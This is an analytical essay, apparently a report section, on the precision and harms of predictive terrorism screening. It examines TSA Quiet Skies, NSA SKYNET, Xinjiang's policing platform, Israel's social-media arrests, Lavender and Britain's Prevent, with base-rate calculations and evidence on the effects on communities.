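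If that calculation is right, about two people in an equally large random group would have gone on the watchlist, so the rules had some predictive value. But if one passenger in 100,000 is a terrorist, a thirtyfold improvement raises the chance that a selected passenger is one to only about one in 3,300, or 0.03%. With the invented costs used earlier, that would be too low to justify opening a file on someone, let alone having air marshals follow them.

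Pekoske's measure of success is also weak. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone is a terrorist, and observing harmless travellers may make them more likely to end up on it. The programme may therefore have created some of the evidence in its favour.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. Her department said the program had cost $200 million a year without stopping any terrorist attacks, as The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports. The department also accused the previous administration of using the program against political opponents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called that accusation a lie in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025).

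According to the audit, TSA could not show after eight years that the searches and surveillance made flying safer, and it had never set up a way to find out. This is better evidence against the programme than the lack of a foiled attack, because attacks on American flights were so rare that even an excellent programme might have had none to stop.

### France's secret counts

Under article L. 851-3 of France's Internal Security Code, an algorithm scans communications data, such as who contacted whom and when, without initially identifying anyone. If it detects a possible threat, the Prime Minister can authorise the intelligence services to identify the person after the oversight commission, the CNCTR, gives an opinion. In July 2024, a year before the Constitutional Council's decision, parliament extended the technique to foreign interference for a trial period.

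The article also limits the first authorisation to two months and requires any renewal request to state how many identifiers the program flagged and assess how relevant they were. An overseer could use this information to at least estimate the algorithm's precision. The article does not require the government to publish it, however, so the rule does not help outsiders judge whether the technique works.

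### What the agencies say in defence

Counts of flags and arrests may miss much of the value of screening, because someone planning an attack may give up, or avoid flying, if he expects checks. This deterrence depends on a would-be attacker believing that he might be caught, and random searches can also create that belief. To justify a pattern-based search on these grounds, an agency would need evidence that it deters more attackers than random searches of the same number of people.

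Defenders of mass screening also argue that the value of a lead may be secret, or may become clear only years later. The European Commission says that investigations draw on many sources, which makes it hard to tell how much passenger records contributed. That is a good reason not to judge the system on arrests alone. But screening units often do not learn what happened to the people they flagged, and secrecy from the public does not explain why.

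Staff in these units told the Commission that they needed such feedback to improve their methods. The authorities that received the flags gave several reasons for not providing it, including confidentiality and unfinished investigations. In one country, they believed they had no legal basis for using personal data to report back on individual cases. A privacy rule may have prevented that country's unit from finding out how often it cast suspicion on innocent people. Regular totals for each screening rule, without names, would avoid much of this problem. They could show how many flags led to a confirmed suspect, how many led nowhere and how many cases were still open.

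The Commission also relies on manual review, which EU law requires for every match before the authorities act on it. In Germany, staff dropped about 59% of flagged cases in 2025, which suggests that the review is more than a formality. If all 100 staff in the German unit reviewed cases, each would have handled about 11 per working day, which should leave time for a proper check.

Review works much better for matches with a list than for matches with a pattern. When a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, a date of birth or passport number can usually show whether they are the same person. The reviewer has no similar test for a passenger flagged because of an odd route and a cash payment, and checking further travel records may only lead the reviewer to repeat the first stage's mistake. The high share of flags that reviewers drop is therefore weak evidence of how well they correct the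 mistakes of pattern-based searches.

Review also comes too late to prevent some harms. In the German search of 2001, police put about 32,000 people in a national database of possible sleepers before anyone had specific grounds to suspect them.

### Rules written by people

The German profile search, the EU's criteria and Quiet Skies all relied on rules that people wrote, usually from past investigations or intelligence. None is known to have used a model that learned rules from examples. The French law requires each authorisation to specify the algorithm's parameters, but the public does not know whether people chose them.

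The poor results of these programmes are therefore not direct evidence about machine learning. A learned model can combine many weak signals, so it might find more terrorists for the same number of false alarms. With written rules, however, an official can explain why a passenger matched, and a court can see that a profile relies on religion, as happened in Germany.

However, the programmes show that it would be hard to build and test a learned model with the agencies' current records, because they contain few confirmed outcomes. The German search of 2001 found no true cases, and the EU's screening units receive little feedback. The only outcomes TSA could offer were 58 later additions to a watchlist, so a model trained on its results would learn to predict officials' watchlist decisions. An agency that wanted to replace its rules with machine learning would first have to record outcomes,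 which would also show whether the existing rules were worth keeping.

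## Leaked and investigated systems used to detain or kill

European and American governments have published at least partial results of their passenger screening. Much less is public about systems that agencies have reportedly used to detain people or choose whom to kill. Leaked documents, anonymous insiders and a few press briefings have revealed four of these systems in some detail: an American search for al-Qaeda couriers, a Chinese police platform, an Israeli search for lone attackers, and the targeting system Lavender.

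### SKYNET's search for couriers

In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented a way to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked their slides, *SKYNET* (2012), and the American news site The Intercept (2015) published them. The analysts used phone metadata, which shows whom a person calls, when and from where, but not what anyone says. The metadata covered about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, in Pakistan. One person can have several selectors, so it probably covered fewer people.

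The program described each phone by 80 features of its owner's calls and travel. A second presentation, which The Intercept also published, mentions frequent changes of SIM card, phones that only receive calls, and overnight trips. The simplest detector averaged the features of known couriers' phones and looked for others close to that average. A random forest, the same type of model that Ding and Krieg used to forecast attacks, did much better. The analysts then added training examples they found by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier". The table shows how many other phones each version wrongly flagged when the analysts set the cut-off to miss half of the couriers.

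| Version | False positive rate | Equivalent among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier (best result) | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, point out that a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. It is still poor for finding couriers. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the best version would find 50 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other phones, a precision of about 1%.

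Even these error rates are uncertain, because the analysts had only seven known couriers' phones to test with. A critic quoted by SC Magazine, a computer security publication, said the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The analysts held out one phone at a time, trained the model on the rest, and checked whether it could pick out the missing phone from 100,000 random ones. This is a reasonable way to use a tiny sample, but it shows only that the known couriers resembled one another. The couriers the agency was still looking for may have used their phones differently.

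Popular Science described the training data as seven known terrorists, but the slides list seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards. If one man used two of them, the model could have been trained on one and tested on the other, which would make the test too easy. Seven phones are also too few to measure recall precisely. If a cut-off catches four of them, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The lowest false positive rate is based on eight of the 100,000 random phones, so the number of false positives across Pakistan could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

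For the extra training examples, the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model partly learned what they already considered suspicious.

The best evidence for SKYNET is a trial on all 55 million phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores, whereas 500 random phones would have included fewer than one. The ranking therefore found people who interested the NSA, but not necessarily couriers. The Intercept reports that the top results included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides give no outcome for the other 479 phones.

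One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and a reporter who travels to meet militants can leave the same phone records as a courier. Hosni and Vulpiani observe that Zaidan was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda in one sense, but that a classifier probably cannot distinguish a journalist's link from a member's.

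The slide shows that Zaidan already had a number in the government's terrorist database, so suspicion of him did not start with SKYNET. But the analysts used him to show that their method worked. If the earlier label was wrong, the model repeated the agency's mistake and the analysts counted this as a success.

Nobody has publicly traced a drone strike to a SKYNET score. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reports that metadata often helped to identify drone targets, but neither statement shows that SKYNET chose any of them. The slides describe the results as preliminary. The second presentation, which the American Civil Liberties Union summarises in *SKYNET* (2015), includes a stage of "analytic triage" after the automated analysis. Intelligence agencies may also gain more by tracking a courier than by killing one,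 since the CIA found bin Laden that way. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the program, and the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people remains unsupported.

### One week in Xinjiang

The link between a flag and its consequences is much clearer in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine records about residents and flag people as suspicious. Journalists published several of the platform's internal bulletins in November 2019 as part of the China Cables leak.

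The bulletins give examples of what could bring someone to the authorities' attention. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the regional Communist Party command behind the crackdown, reports at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times in less than two years. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. These are pattern-based searches, but simple database queries could produce both lists without machine learning.

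*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) lists 24,412 "suspicious persons" whom the platform flagged in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017, and records what happened to them.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being because officials were unable to | 5,508 | 23% |
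| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The prefectures' figures add up to 24,612 people, 200 more than the stated total, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the main result. Officials detained 89% of the 18,485 people they reached and dealt with.

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if officials cleared all 419 people without an outcome, that would be only 2% of those flagged. In the European Union's passenger screening, by contrast, reviewers dropped most of the flags.

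The command told local officials to choose a response according to the "tags" the platform had given each person. The options were criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation, and "prevention and control". Officials were to respond more harshly to people who had several tags or belonged to a group whose members had many. The instructions do not require evidence that the person was planning violence.

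Officials had found many errors and gaps in the data. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some identity documents belonged to the dead. The command called people and leads that were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them harder, whereas an agency concerned about false positives would treat such problems as a reason to doubt the flag. It also told officials to enter people they found unreliable into the platform for further monitoring. Their suspicions thus became new data, creating a feedback loop like those in predictive policing.

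The bulletin covers one week in one part of Xinjiang. It does not show how many of the people were dangerous or how long they stayed in the camps, so nobody can calculate the platform's precision from it. Local officials carried out some kind of verification, but the outcomes suggest it rarely helped the person flagged. China's embassy in London dismissed the leaked documents as fabricated, and the Chinese government has said the camps were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism.

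### Israel's search for lone attackers

Israel monitored social media in response to a series of attacks. In *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel*, Chorev counts about 340 lone attacks by Palestinians between October 2015 and October 2016, mostly with knives. The attackers were 21 years old on average, and most had no instructions from an organisation.

Most of what the public knows about the system comes from briefings that Israeli officials gave to the press. The newspaper Haaretz obtained a recording of a July 2016 briefing and combined it with court records and interviews in a 2017 investigation, which the academics' group AURDIP reposted as *The Facebook arrests*. Israel's military censor removed passages about how the system worked.

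According to the officer who gave the briefing, dozens of intelligence staff built three or four general profiles from the first attackers. The profiles combined age, home area, personal problems, social media posts and any attacks by relatives. Most of the possible attackers the system identified were under 25, and about 40% were going through personal hardship. The algorithms also looked for "tripwire" terms associated with earlier attackers' writings, such as "sword of Allah", according to a press report in Daily Alert's digest *Trending Topics*.

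In a little over a year, the system identified about 2,200 Palestinians who officials believed were considering or planning an attack. Israel arrested about 400 of them. It gave another 400 names to the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, and the Authority's security forces arrested and warned those people. The other 1,400 or so were apparently not arrested. Officers met almost daily to decide what to do about each person, and the options included a telephone call or a visit to the parents. "You still need an analyst," the officer said, explaining that the army could not arrest everyone who had merely wondered about stabbing a soldier.

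One case from the briefing shows how such a system can work well. In March 2016, the system flagged a 17-year-old girl who seemed to be depressed and in conflict with her parents. Police stopped her taxi on the way to a junction where many attacks had happened and found a knife. Depression and family conflict would have been very weak grounds for detaining her, but the search produced physical evidence.

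Su'ad Zariqat, a 29-year-old widow, told Haaretz that soldiers arrested her in December 2015 and showed her a Facebook post with a picture of her husband, who had died in a road accident, and the words "May God unite us in heaven". Her interrogator seemed worried by a word related to *shahid*, or martyr, which Palestinians also use for people who die in accidents. She spent eight months in administrative detention. According to New Lines Magazine, this procedure lets Israel hold someone without charge indefinitely because the security services suspect future violence.

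Haaretz says that Zariqat fitted the profile but does not show that the system flagged her. She had also served a prison sentence in 2008 over contacts with hostile organisations, and the evidence behind most administrative detentions is secret. Her case therefore shows how an investigator can read an innocent phrase as a threat, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the software made that mistake.

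Prosecutors also acted on predictions by charging people suspected of planning attacks with incitement, if they had written posts that could count as incitement. Maurice Hirsch, a former chief military prosecutor for the West Bank, told Haaretz that prosecutors had to consider criminal charges before administrative detention. The West Bank's military courts heard 160 to 170 incitement cases involving social media between October 2015 and the end of 2016. A conviction in such a case rests on what the person posted, so it does not prove that the prediction of an attack was right.

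### Did the arrests prevent attacks?

Gilad Erdan, then Israel's public security minister, said in June 2018 that the monitoring had foiled more than 200 attacks and that the people arrested had confessed to planning them. *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018), an Associated Press report carried by Inquirer News, also quotes Hanan Ashrawi, a senior Palestinian official, who doubted the confessions because anyone can be pressured into confessing. Erdan's office said police quickly released people they had misidentified, but there were no figures on how many.

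If all 200 confessions were genuine and came from the 2,200 people flagged, the system's precision would be about 9%. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different officials and dates. A precision of 9% would be far higher than a search of the general population would achieve, and high enough to justify many mild interventions. It would not justify a month's detention, which required a probability of 20% under the invented figures used earlier.

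Officials also pointed to the fall in attacks. Attempted attacks peaked at 80 in October 2015 and fell below 20 a month from April 2016. Erdan's ministry counted 170 serious attacks in 2016, 90 in 2017 and 25 in the first months of 2018. Yisrael Katz, then intelligence affairs minister, acknowledged that some of those arrested may have been "borderline cases" who had not decided to attack. But he argued that the authorities must have arrested the right people, because attacks fell after the arrests.

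Without a comparable area that had no monitoring, nobody can tell how much of the fall in violence was due to the arrests. Waves of violence often subside, and Israel was taking other security measures at the same time. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Israel anti terror method*, itself credits the monitoring in combination with those measures.

The ministry also says that 60% of lone attackers between 2015 and 2017 signalled their intent on social media. A search of posts would miss most of the other 40%, so its recall could be at most about 60%. The figure doesn't measure precision, which is the share of flagged people who are attackers. Suppose a million people use social media, 340 of them are attackers, and 2% of the others write something that looks similar. The search would flag 204 attackers and about 20,000 other people, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

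Guy Caspi, who ran a company that supplied predictive systems to Israeli security agencies, told Haaretz that intelligence organisations did not care about "2 or 3 percent of false positives". If he meant the share of innocent people flagged, that rate would flag 20,000 to 30,000 of every million innocent people screened.

The error rate is especially hard to measure when a system looks for people who have not yet decided whether to attack. The officer at the 2016 briefing said that a week before an attack, "the kid doesn't know that he is a terrorist yet". If he is arrested then, no one can learn what he would have done. The army told Haaretz that the newspaper's reporters had taken the briefing out of context, but the army did not identify any inaccuracies. It said that detention orders rest on established security information and that judges review them.

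### Lavender

Lavender is a system for selecting targets in a war. It estimates whether a person in Gaza is a member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and does not forecast attacks. It is relevant here because it also turns data about a population into a score for each person, with far graver consequences.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune (2024) summarised the account but could not verify it.

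According to the officers, Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. This must mean that about 10% of the 37,000 people on the list, or about 3,700, were wrongly included. If Lavender had instead flagged 10% of all innocent people in Gaza, which had more than two million residents, the list would have had around 200,000 names.

Those 3,700 people would be about 0.17% of Gaza's population, almost the same as the false positive rate of SKYNET's first random forest. Yet Lavender's reported precision was 90%, while SKYNET's would have been far below 1% if 100 phones in Pakistan had belonged to couriers. The main reason is the base rate, since members of armed groups made up a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's phone users.

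Even the 90% figure may be too high. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, and if the army checked Lavender against similar labels, it would have counted some civilians as correct results. An average also understates the risk to people near the cut-off. If 98% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were militants, 90% accuracy across the whole list would mean that only about 81% of the other 17,000 were militants, and nearly one in five of those 17,000 would be there by mistake.

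A careful review could have removed many of these people, but early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence, according to an extract from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024). One source said that officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take roughly 18 working years. Checking the target's sex would catch some mistaken identities, but not men whom the system had wrongly identified as militants.

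These officers reportedly had permission not to check, so this is more than automation bias. The Conversation recounts reports that a third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when targets returned home, often to their families. Strikes at that moment could kill relatives who were not on the list, even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

The army disputes this account, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement published by The Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. A person can formally make every decision and still spend only 20 seconds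 on each, so the real disagreement is over how thorough the checks were. Only the army's records could settle this, and they are not public.

### Later evidence, from 2025 and 2026

No later disclosure has confirmed or refuted Lavender's reported error rate. In September 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data* reported that leaked records showed only one in four of the people Israel had detained from Gaza were militants. Israel had also released more than 2,500 prisoners it had classified as "unlawful combatants", partly because its prisons were overcrowded. These figures suggest that official classifications of people in Gaza were often wrong, which would be a serious problem for any model trained or tested on them. They do not measure Lavender's accuracy, because soldiers can detain people without a Lavender score.

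Coverage of an American strike in 2026 is a warning against blaming software without evidence. On 28 February, US forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them young girls. Much of the coverage asked whether Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, had selected the school. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and that the strike resulted from human choices over many years. The case did not involve predicting terrorism, but reports about Lavender and SKYNET can cause the same confusion if they say a program killed people and omit the officials who decided how to use it.

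### How a flag becomes a detention or a strike

| System | Flagged | Gravest reported response | Share who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | 4,400 to 99,000 phones, by calculation | No strike publicly traced to a score | Unknown |
| Xinjiang platform, one week | 24,412 people | Detention | 67% |
| Israel's lone-attacker search | About 2,200 people | Arrest, including by the Palestinian Authority | About 36% |
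| Lavender | Up to 37,000 people | Lethal strike | Unknown |

The severity of the response did not depend on the strength of the evidence. Officials in Xinjiang sent people to camps over tags that could reflect something as trivial as closing an account, because their orders prescribed a measure for each type of tag. Israeli officers searching for lone attackers had stronger grounds for suspicion in some cases, yet they could choose to call the suspect's parents. Lavender's reported precision was far higher than any plausible figure for SKYNET, but the army had reportedly approved a lethal response to its flags, so anyone flagged by mistake could be killed.

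In each case that ended in a grave act, officials had adopted a rule that let an uncertain score lead to it. They could have required independent evidence first, as when police searched the girl in the taxi, or reserved the harshest measures for people whose conduct justified them. A more accurate model would have made fewer mistakes, but closing an account would still not have justified imprisoning anyone.

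The software still mattered because it supplied names faster than investigators could have. Officials in southern Xinjiang received more than 24,000 names in a week, and their superiors then criticised them for not pursuing the difficult cases hard enough. When an agency acts on every name, a longer list leads to more detentions or strikes and leaves less time to check each person.

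## Effects on the communities under suspicion

Suspicion can also change the behaviour of people no system has flagged. Residents who think the police regard their whole community as dangerous may stop discussing politics, avoid their mosque, or say nothing when a neighbour worries them. Researchers have studied these effects through surveys, interviews and records of what people read online. The studies below deal with policing and surveillance in general, and none isolates the effect of a predictive model.

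### Who would report a threat

Tips from the public are valuable because terrorists are so rare. A friend or relative may hear someone talk about an attack, and bank and travel records would not show that conversation. Software that ranks tips, like the FBI's, is useless unless people send them in.

Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, studied what makes Muslim Americans willing to help the police fight terrorism. They surveyed 300 Muslims in New York City by telephone between March and June 2009, with a response rate of 47%. Separate sets of questions measured general willingness to cooperate and willingness to alert the police to a possible threat, such as someone visiting radical websites.

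The study compared two explanations. People may help because they expect to benefit, in which case those who think terrorism is a serious threat and the police are effective should be more willing to help. Or they may help because they think the authorities follow procedural justice, which means listening to the community when making policy, applying rules neutrally and treating people with respect.

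The table shows how strongly some of these beliefs predicted willingness to help. A coefficient of 0.27 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a belief were, on average, 0.27 standard deviations more willing to help, with the other factors held constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Belief or attitude | Work with the police | Alert the police to a threat |
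|---|---|---|
| The authorities carry out policy fairly | 0.27* | 0.07 |
| The authorities make policy fairly | 0.11 | 0.19* |
| Identification with America | 0.12 | 0.28* |
| Preference for order over freedom | 0.14 | 0.25* |
| Muslims face discrimination in society | −0.22* | −0.18* |
| Terrorism is a serious threat | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| The police are effective against terrorism | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Fairness clearly predicted general cooperation better than perceived threat or police effectiveness did. Its advantage is less clear for alerting the police, which matters more for intelligence, because the gap between 0.19 for fair policy-making and 0.12 for effectiveness could easily be due to chance in a sample of 300. Identification with America was the strongest single predictor. Religiosity did not significantly predict either kind of help.

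Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer (2011), in *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing*, repeated the study with 300 Muslims in London. Fairness again predicted both kinds of cooperation better than police effectiveness or the severity of the threat did. In New York, legitimacy, the belief that people ought to trust and obey the police, explained part of this link. In London, fairness predicted cooperation directly, and legitimacy had no connection with it. Murphy, Madon and Cherney (2017) surveyed 800 Muslims in Australia and also found that those who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to cooperate. Similar results in three countries make it unlikely that the New York finding was a fluke.

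These surveys measured what people said they would do. They also can't show that fair treatment causes cooperation, because someone who already likes the police may both judge them fair and want to help them. The New York sample was also limited to households that had landlines and that a data company had listed as Muslim.

Tyler and colleagues describe a study by LaFree and others of six highly visible British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland. Attacks fell after one of them, a large military operation, but rose significantly after two others. LaFree and his co-authors suggest that mistaken arrests and internment without trial contributed to the backlash. These measures were far harsher than a database search, so the study is more relevant to what agencies do after a model flags someone than to the flagging itself.

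An agency should weigh the plots a model may reveal against the tips it may lose from communities under suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that tips reveal four of every ten plots and a new model reveals one of the other six. If resentment of the model cuts tips by more than about a quarter, the agency will find fewer plots than before. A model that rarely finds an attacker could therefore be counterproductive even if it deterred only a small share of informants.

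### New York's Muslims after the leaks

The New York survey also asked how often people thought the police used certain tactics. Those who believed that officers often searched members of their community in public gave lower ratings to police decision-making (coefficient −0.25) and to how the police treated people (−0.17). The coefficients for covert surveillance were −0.05 and −0.04, too small to be significant. An agency might conclude that secret monitoring does little damage to trust.

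The same data give reason to doubt that conclusion. People who thought covert surveillance was common were significantly less likely to think that the authorities made policy fairly (−0.16), and this was the kind of fairness that predicted willingness to report a threat. The survey also took place before most New Yorkers knew the extent of the monitoring. In August 2011 the Associated Press began publishing leaked documents about a police unit that mapped Muslim life across the city. The unit listed 28 "ancestries of interest". Officers in the wider programme recorded which restaurants showed Al Jazeera and how often Muslim students prayed on a rafting trip.

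*Mapping Muslims*, by MACLC, CLEAR and AALDEF, three New York civil liberties and legal groups, describes the effects after the disclosures. The groups interviewed 57 American Muslims, including students, imams, business owners and former police intelligence staff. All 57 said surveillance had affected them negatively. Some avoided talking about politics or foreign policy, and parents told their children to stay out of Muslim student groups. Many were wary of newcomers and converts, fearing they might be informants. Communities that shun newcomers are also less likely to notice when a newcomer becomes dangerous.

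A man the report calls Omar saw someone snatch a woman's phone near his home. He called the police and waited with her until they arrived. When an officer later phoned him and asked for his name, he refused to give it because it was obviously Muslim and he feared what the police might do with it. The police lost a named witness to a street theft that had nothing to do with terrorism.

The interviews cannot show how common such reactions were, because the groups found people through their own networks, and many of those people belonged to mosques, businesses or student societies named in the leaked files. In the 2009 telephone survey, 76% of respondents trusted law enforcement to make decisions that were good for everyone when investigating terrorism. The contrast with the interviews cannot be attributed entirely to the disclosures, because the two studies chose their participants so differently.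 Interviewees also had other reasons for distrust, including a film hostile to Muslims that the police had shown to recruits.

City officials claimed that police surveillance had stopped 14 terrorist plots. MACLC, CLEAR and AALDEF reply that only three were real potential plots and that the New York police prevented none of them. Their best evidence about the mapping unit is testimony from Thomas Galati, who commanded the police intelligence division. He said in June 2012 that the unit's reports had produced no leads in his six years there.

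The New York programme used informants and undercover officers, not a predictive model, but like a pattern-based search, it chose whom to watch by ancestry and religion instead of conduct. Software could do the same work with fewer officers and might go unnoticed for longer, but if the people being watched found out, they might react much as New York's Muslims did.

### Reading less about terrorism

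Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied behaviour rather than opinions. It compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. The study examined monthly views of articles on 48 topics, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Views of pages about terrorist groups and their methods fell by nearly 30%.

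A "chilling effect" occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. Looking up a terrorist group in an encyclopaedia is lawful, and most people who do it are presumably students, journalists or curious members of the public.

The main difficulty with the method is estimating how many people would have read the articles without the leaks. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Changes in how people use Wikipedia could also have affected the number of views. If views of comparable but harmless articles had fallen by 10% over the same period, surveillance could explain only a fall from 90 to 70 for every 100 earlier views, or about 22%. If they had fallen by 20%, the remaining effect would be about 12%.

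Penney asked people which topics they would worry about looking up. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the University of Toronto research group where he was a fellow, reports that traffic fell further for the topics they considered most sensitive. This makes a chilling effect more plausible, because a general decline in Wikipedia use would not explain the difference. Fading news interest still might, if the most sensitive topics had also been the most prominent in the news. Penney says that chilling effects interact with events such as wars. Some readers probably did avoid these pages out of fear, but the 30% figure is too uncertain to show how many.

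The study also counted page views from the general public, so it cannot show whether Muslims or any other group reacted more strongly. Readers were responding to news of mass surveillance, which does not have to involve prediction.

### When people make the referrals

In Britain's Prevent programme, people rather than software identify those who might become terrorists. Since 2015 the law has required schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to help stop people being drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes the process. A teacher worried about a pupil first consults the school's safeguarding lead, then sends the police a referral form. Specialist officers assess the pupil and may pass the case to a local panel, known as Channel, which can offer mentoring, theological guidance or other support. Support is voluntary, and a referral does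 not create a criminal record.

Referrals to the UK's counter-terror programme reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, up 39% from 7,408 the year before. They concerned 9,957 people, and 36% of the referrals were of children aged 11 to 15, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. V2 Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge* (2026) reports that Channel panels took on 18% of referrals, up from about one in ten a year earlier. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that 56% of referrals involved no identified ideology, and that panels took on only 7% of those. About 36% of the people referred had at least one mental health condition or form of neurodiversity, most commonly autism.

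A Prevent panel takes on people it thinks are at risk and might benefit from support. Nobody knows how many of them would have become terrorists, so the 18% does not measure Prevent's precision. The other 82% were not all mistaken referrals. Officials closed the case of Axel Rudakubana, who went on to murder three girls in Southport in July 2024. Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels* reports that a review found they had closed it too soon and had enough evidence to take it further.

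Referrals between the Southport attack and March 2025 were 34% higher than in the same months a year earlier. The Home Office warned against attributing the rise directly to the attack, but later suggested in a factsheet that the attack had made people more alert to one warning sign, a fascination with extreme violence. People who make referrals can lower their threshold for concern after an attack without anyone deciding that they should. A model's cut-off stays the same until somebody changes it, which makes it easier to audit than a person's threshold.

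The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), a review of Prevent's value for money published in November, found evidence that the programme helps the people it supports. The auditors could not determine whether it was good value, because it is hard to prove that the programme prevents terrorism. They also warned that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increases the risk that areas will treat similar people differently. They criticised the Home Office for doing too little about these pressures.

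The benefits to people in the programme are little guide to how referral affects the much larger number whom panels never take on. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 ended without progressing through Prevent. In about 3,700 cases, an adult reported a child to the police over possible terrorism and the programme went no further. Some of these children may have received useful help from other services, and others may have come away thinking that their teachers saw them as potential terrorists, but the totals do not show how often either happened.

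Amnesty International UK calls Prevent ineffective and discriminatory, and points out that about 80% of referrals in an earlier set of figures did not lead to support. A high drop-out rate does not by itself show discrimination. The latest ethnicity figures cannot show whether there is discrimination either, because the referral form does not require ethnicity and only 52% of referrals include it. Where officials recorded ethnicity, 68% of those referred were white, 18% Asian and 8% black, according to LBC. The true Asian share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the people with missing records were Asian, to 58%, if all of them were. Even complete figures would not show how many people were Muslim, or whether staff would have referred a white pupil for the same remark.

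The Home Office is also testing new ways to identify people at risk online. It has not said in the factsheet whether these use predictive models. If they do, officials could use Prevent to make a rare comparison between referrals by people and flags from software, as long as they record the source and outcome of every case.

### Would better targeting help?

McKendrick's airport example suggests an answer to many of these complaints, since a model that halved the number of searches would disturb far fewer innocent people. The New York survey offers some evidence that fewer searches might also improve trust, because people who thought public searches were common thought the police less fair.

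However, better precision reduces the number of innocent people disturbed only if the agency doesn't also flag many more people. In Prevent, for example, the share of referrals that panels took on nearly doubled in a year, but the number they did not take on also rose, from roughly 6,700 to 8,400, because total referrals grew so fast. A government that promises fewer intrusions should publish the number of people affected as well as the share of correct flags.

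The remaining searches may also fall more heavily on one community. Suppose that 5% of an airport's passengers belong to a minority, and that officers search 10,000 passengers at random. The airport then adopts a model that finds just as many attackers with 5,000 searches, but 40% of the people it selects belong to the minority. The number of minority passengers searched rises from about 500 to 2,000, even though the total number of searches halves.

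| | Random searches | Searches chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the minority | 500 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 3,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Members of the minority would face four times as many searches as before, and they would probably notice this more than the overall drop in searches. If they became less willing to talk to the police, the agency would have to rely more on its own searches for information about them, which would strengthen any feedback loop in its data.

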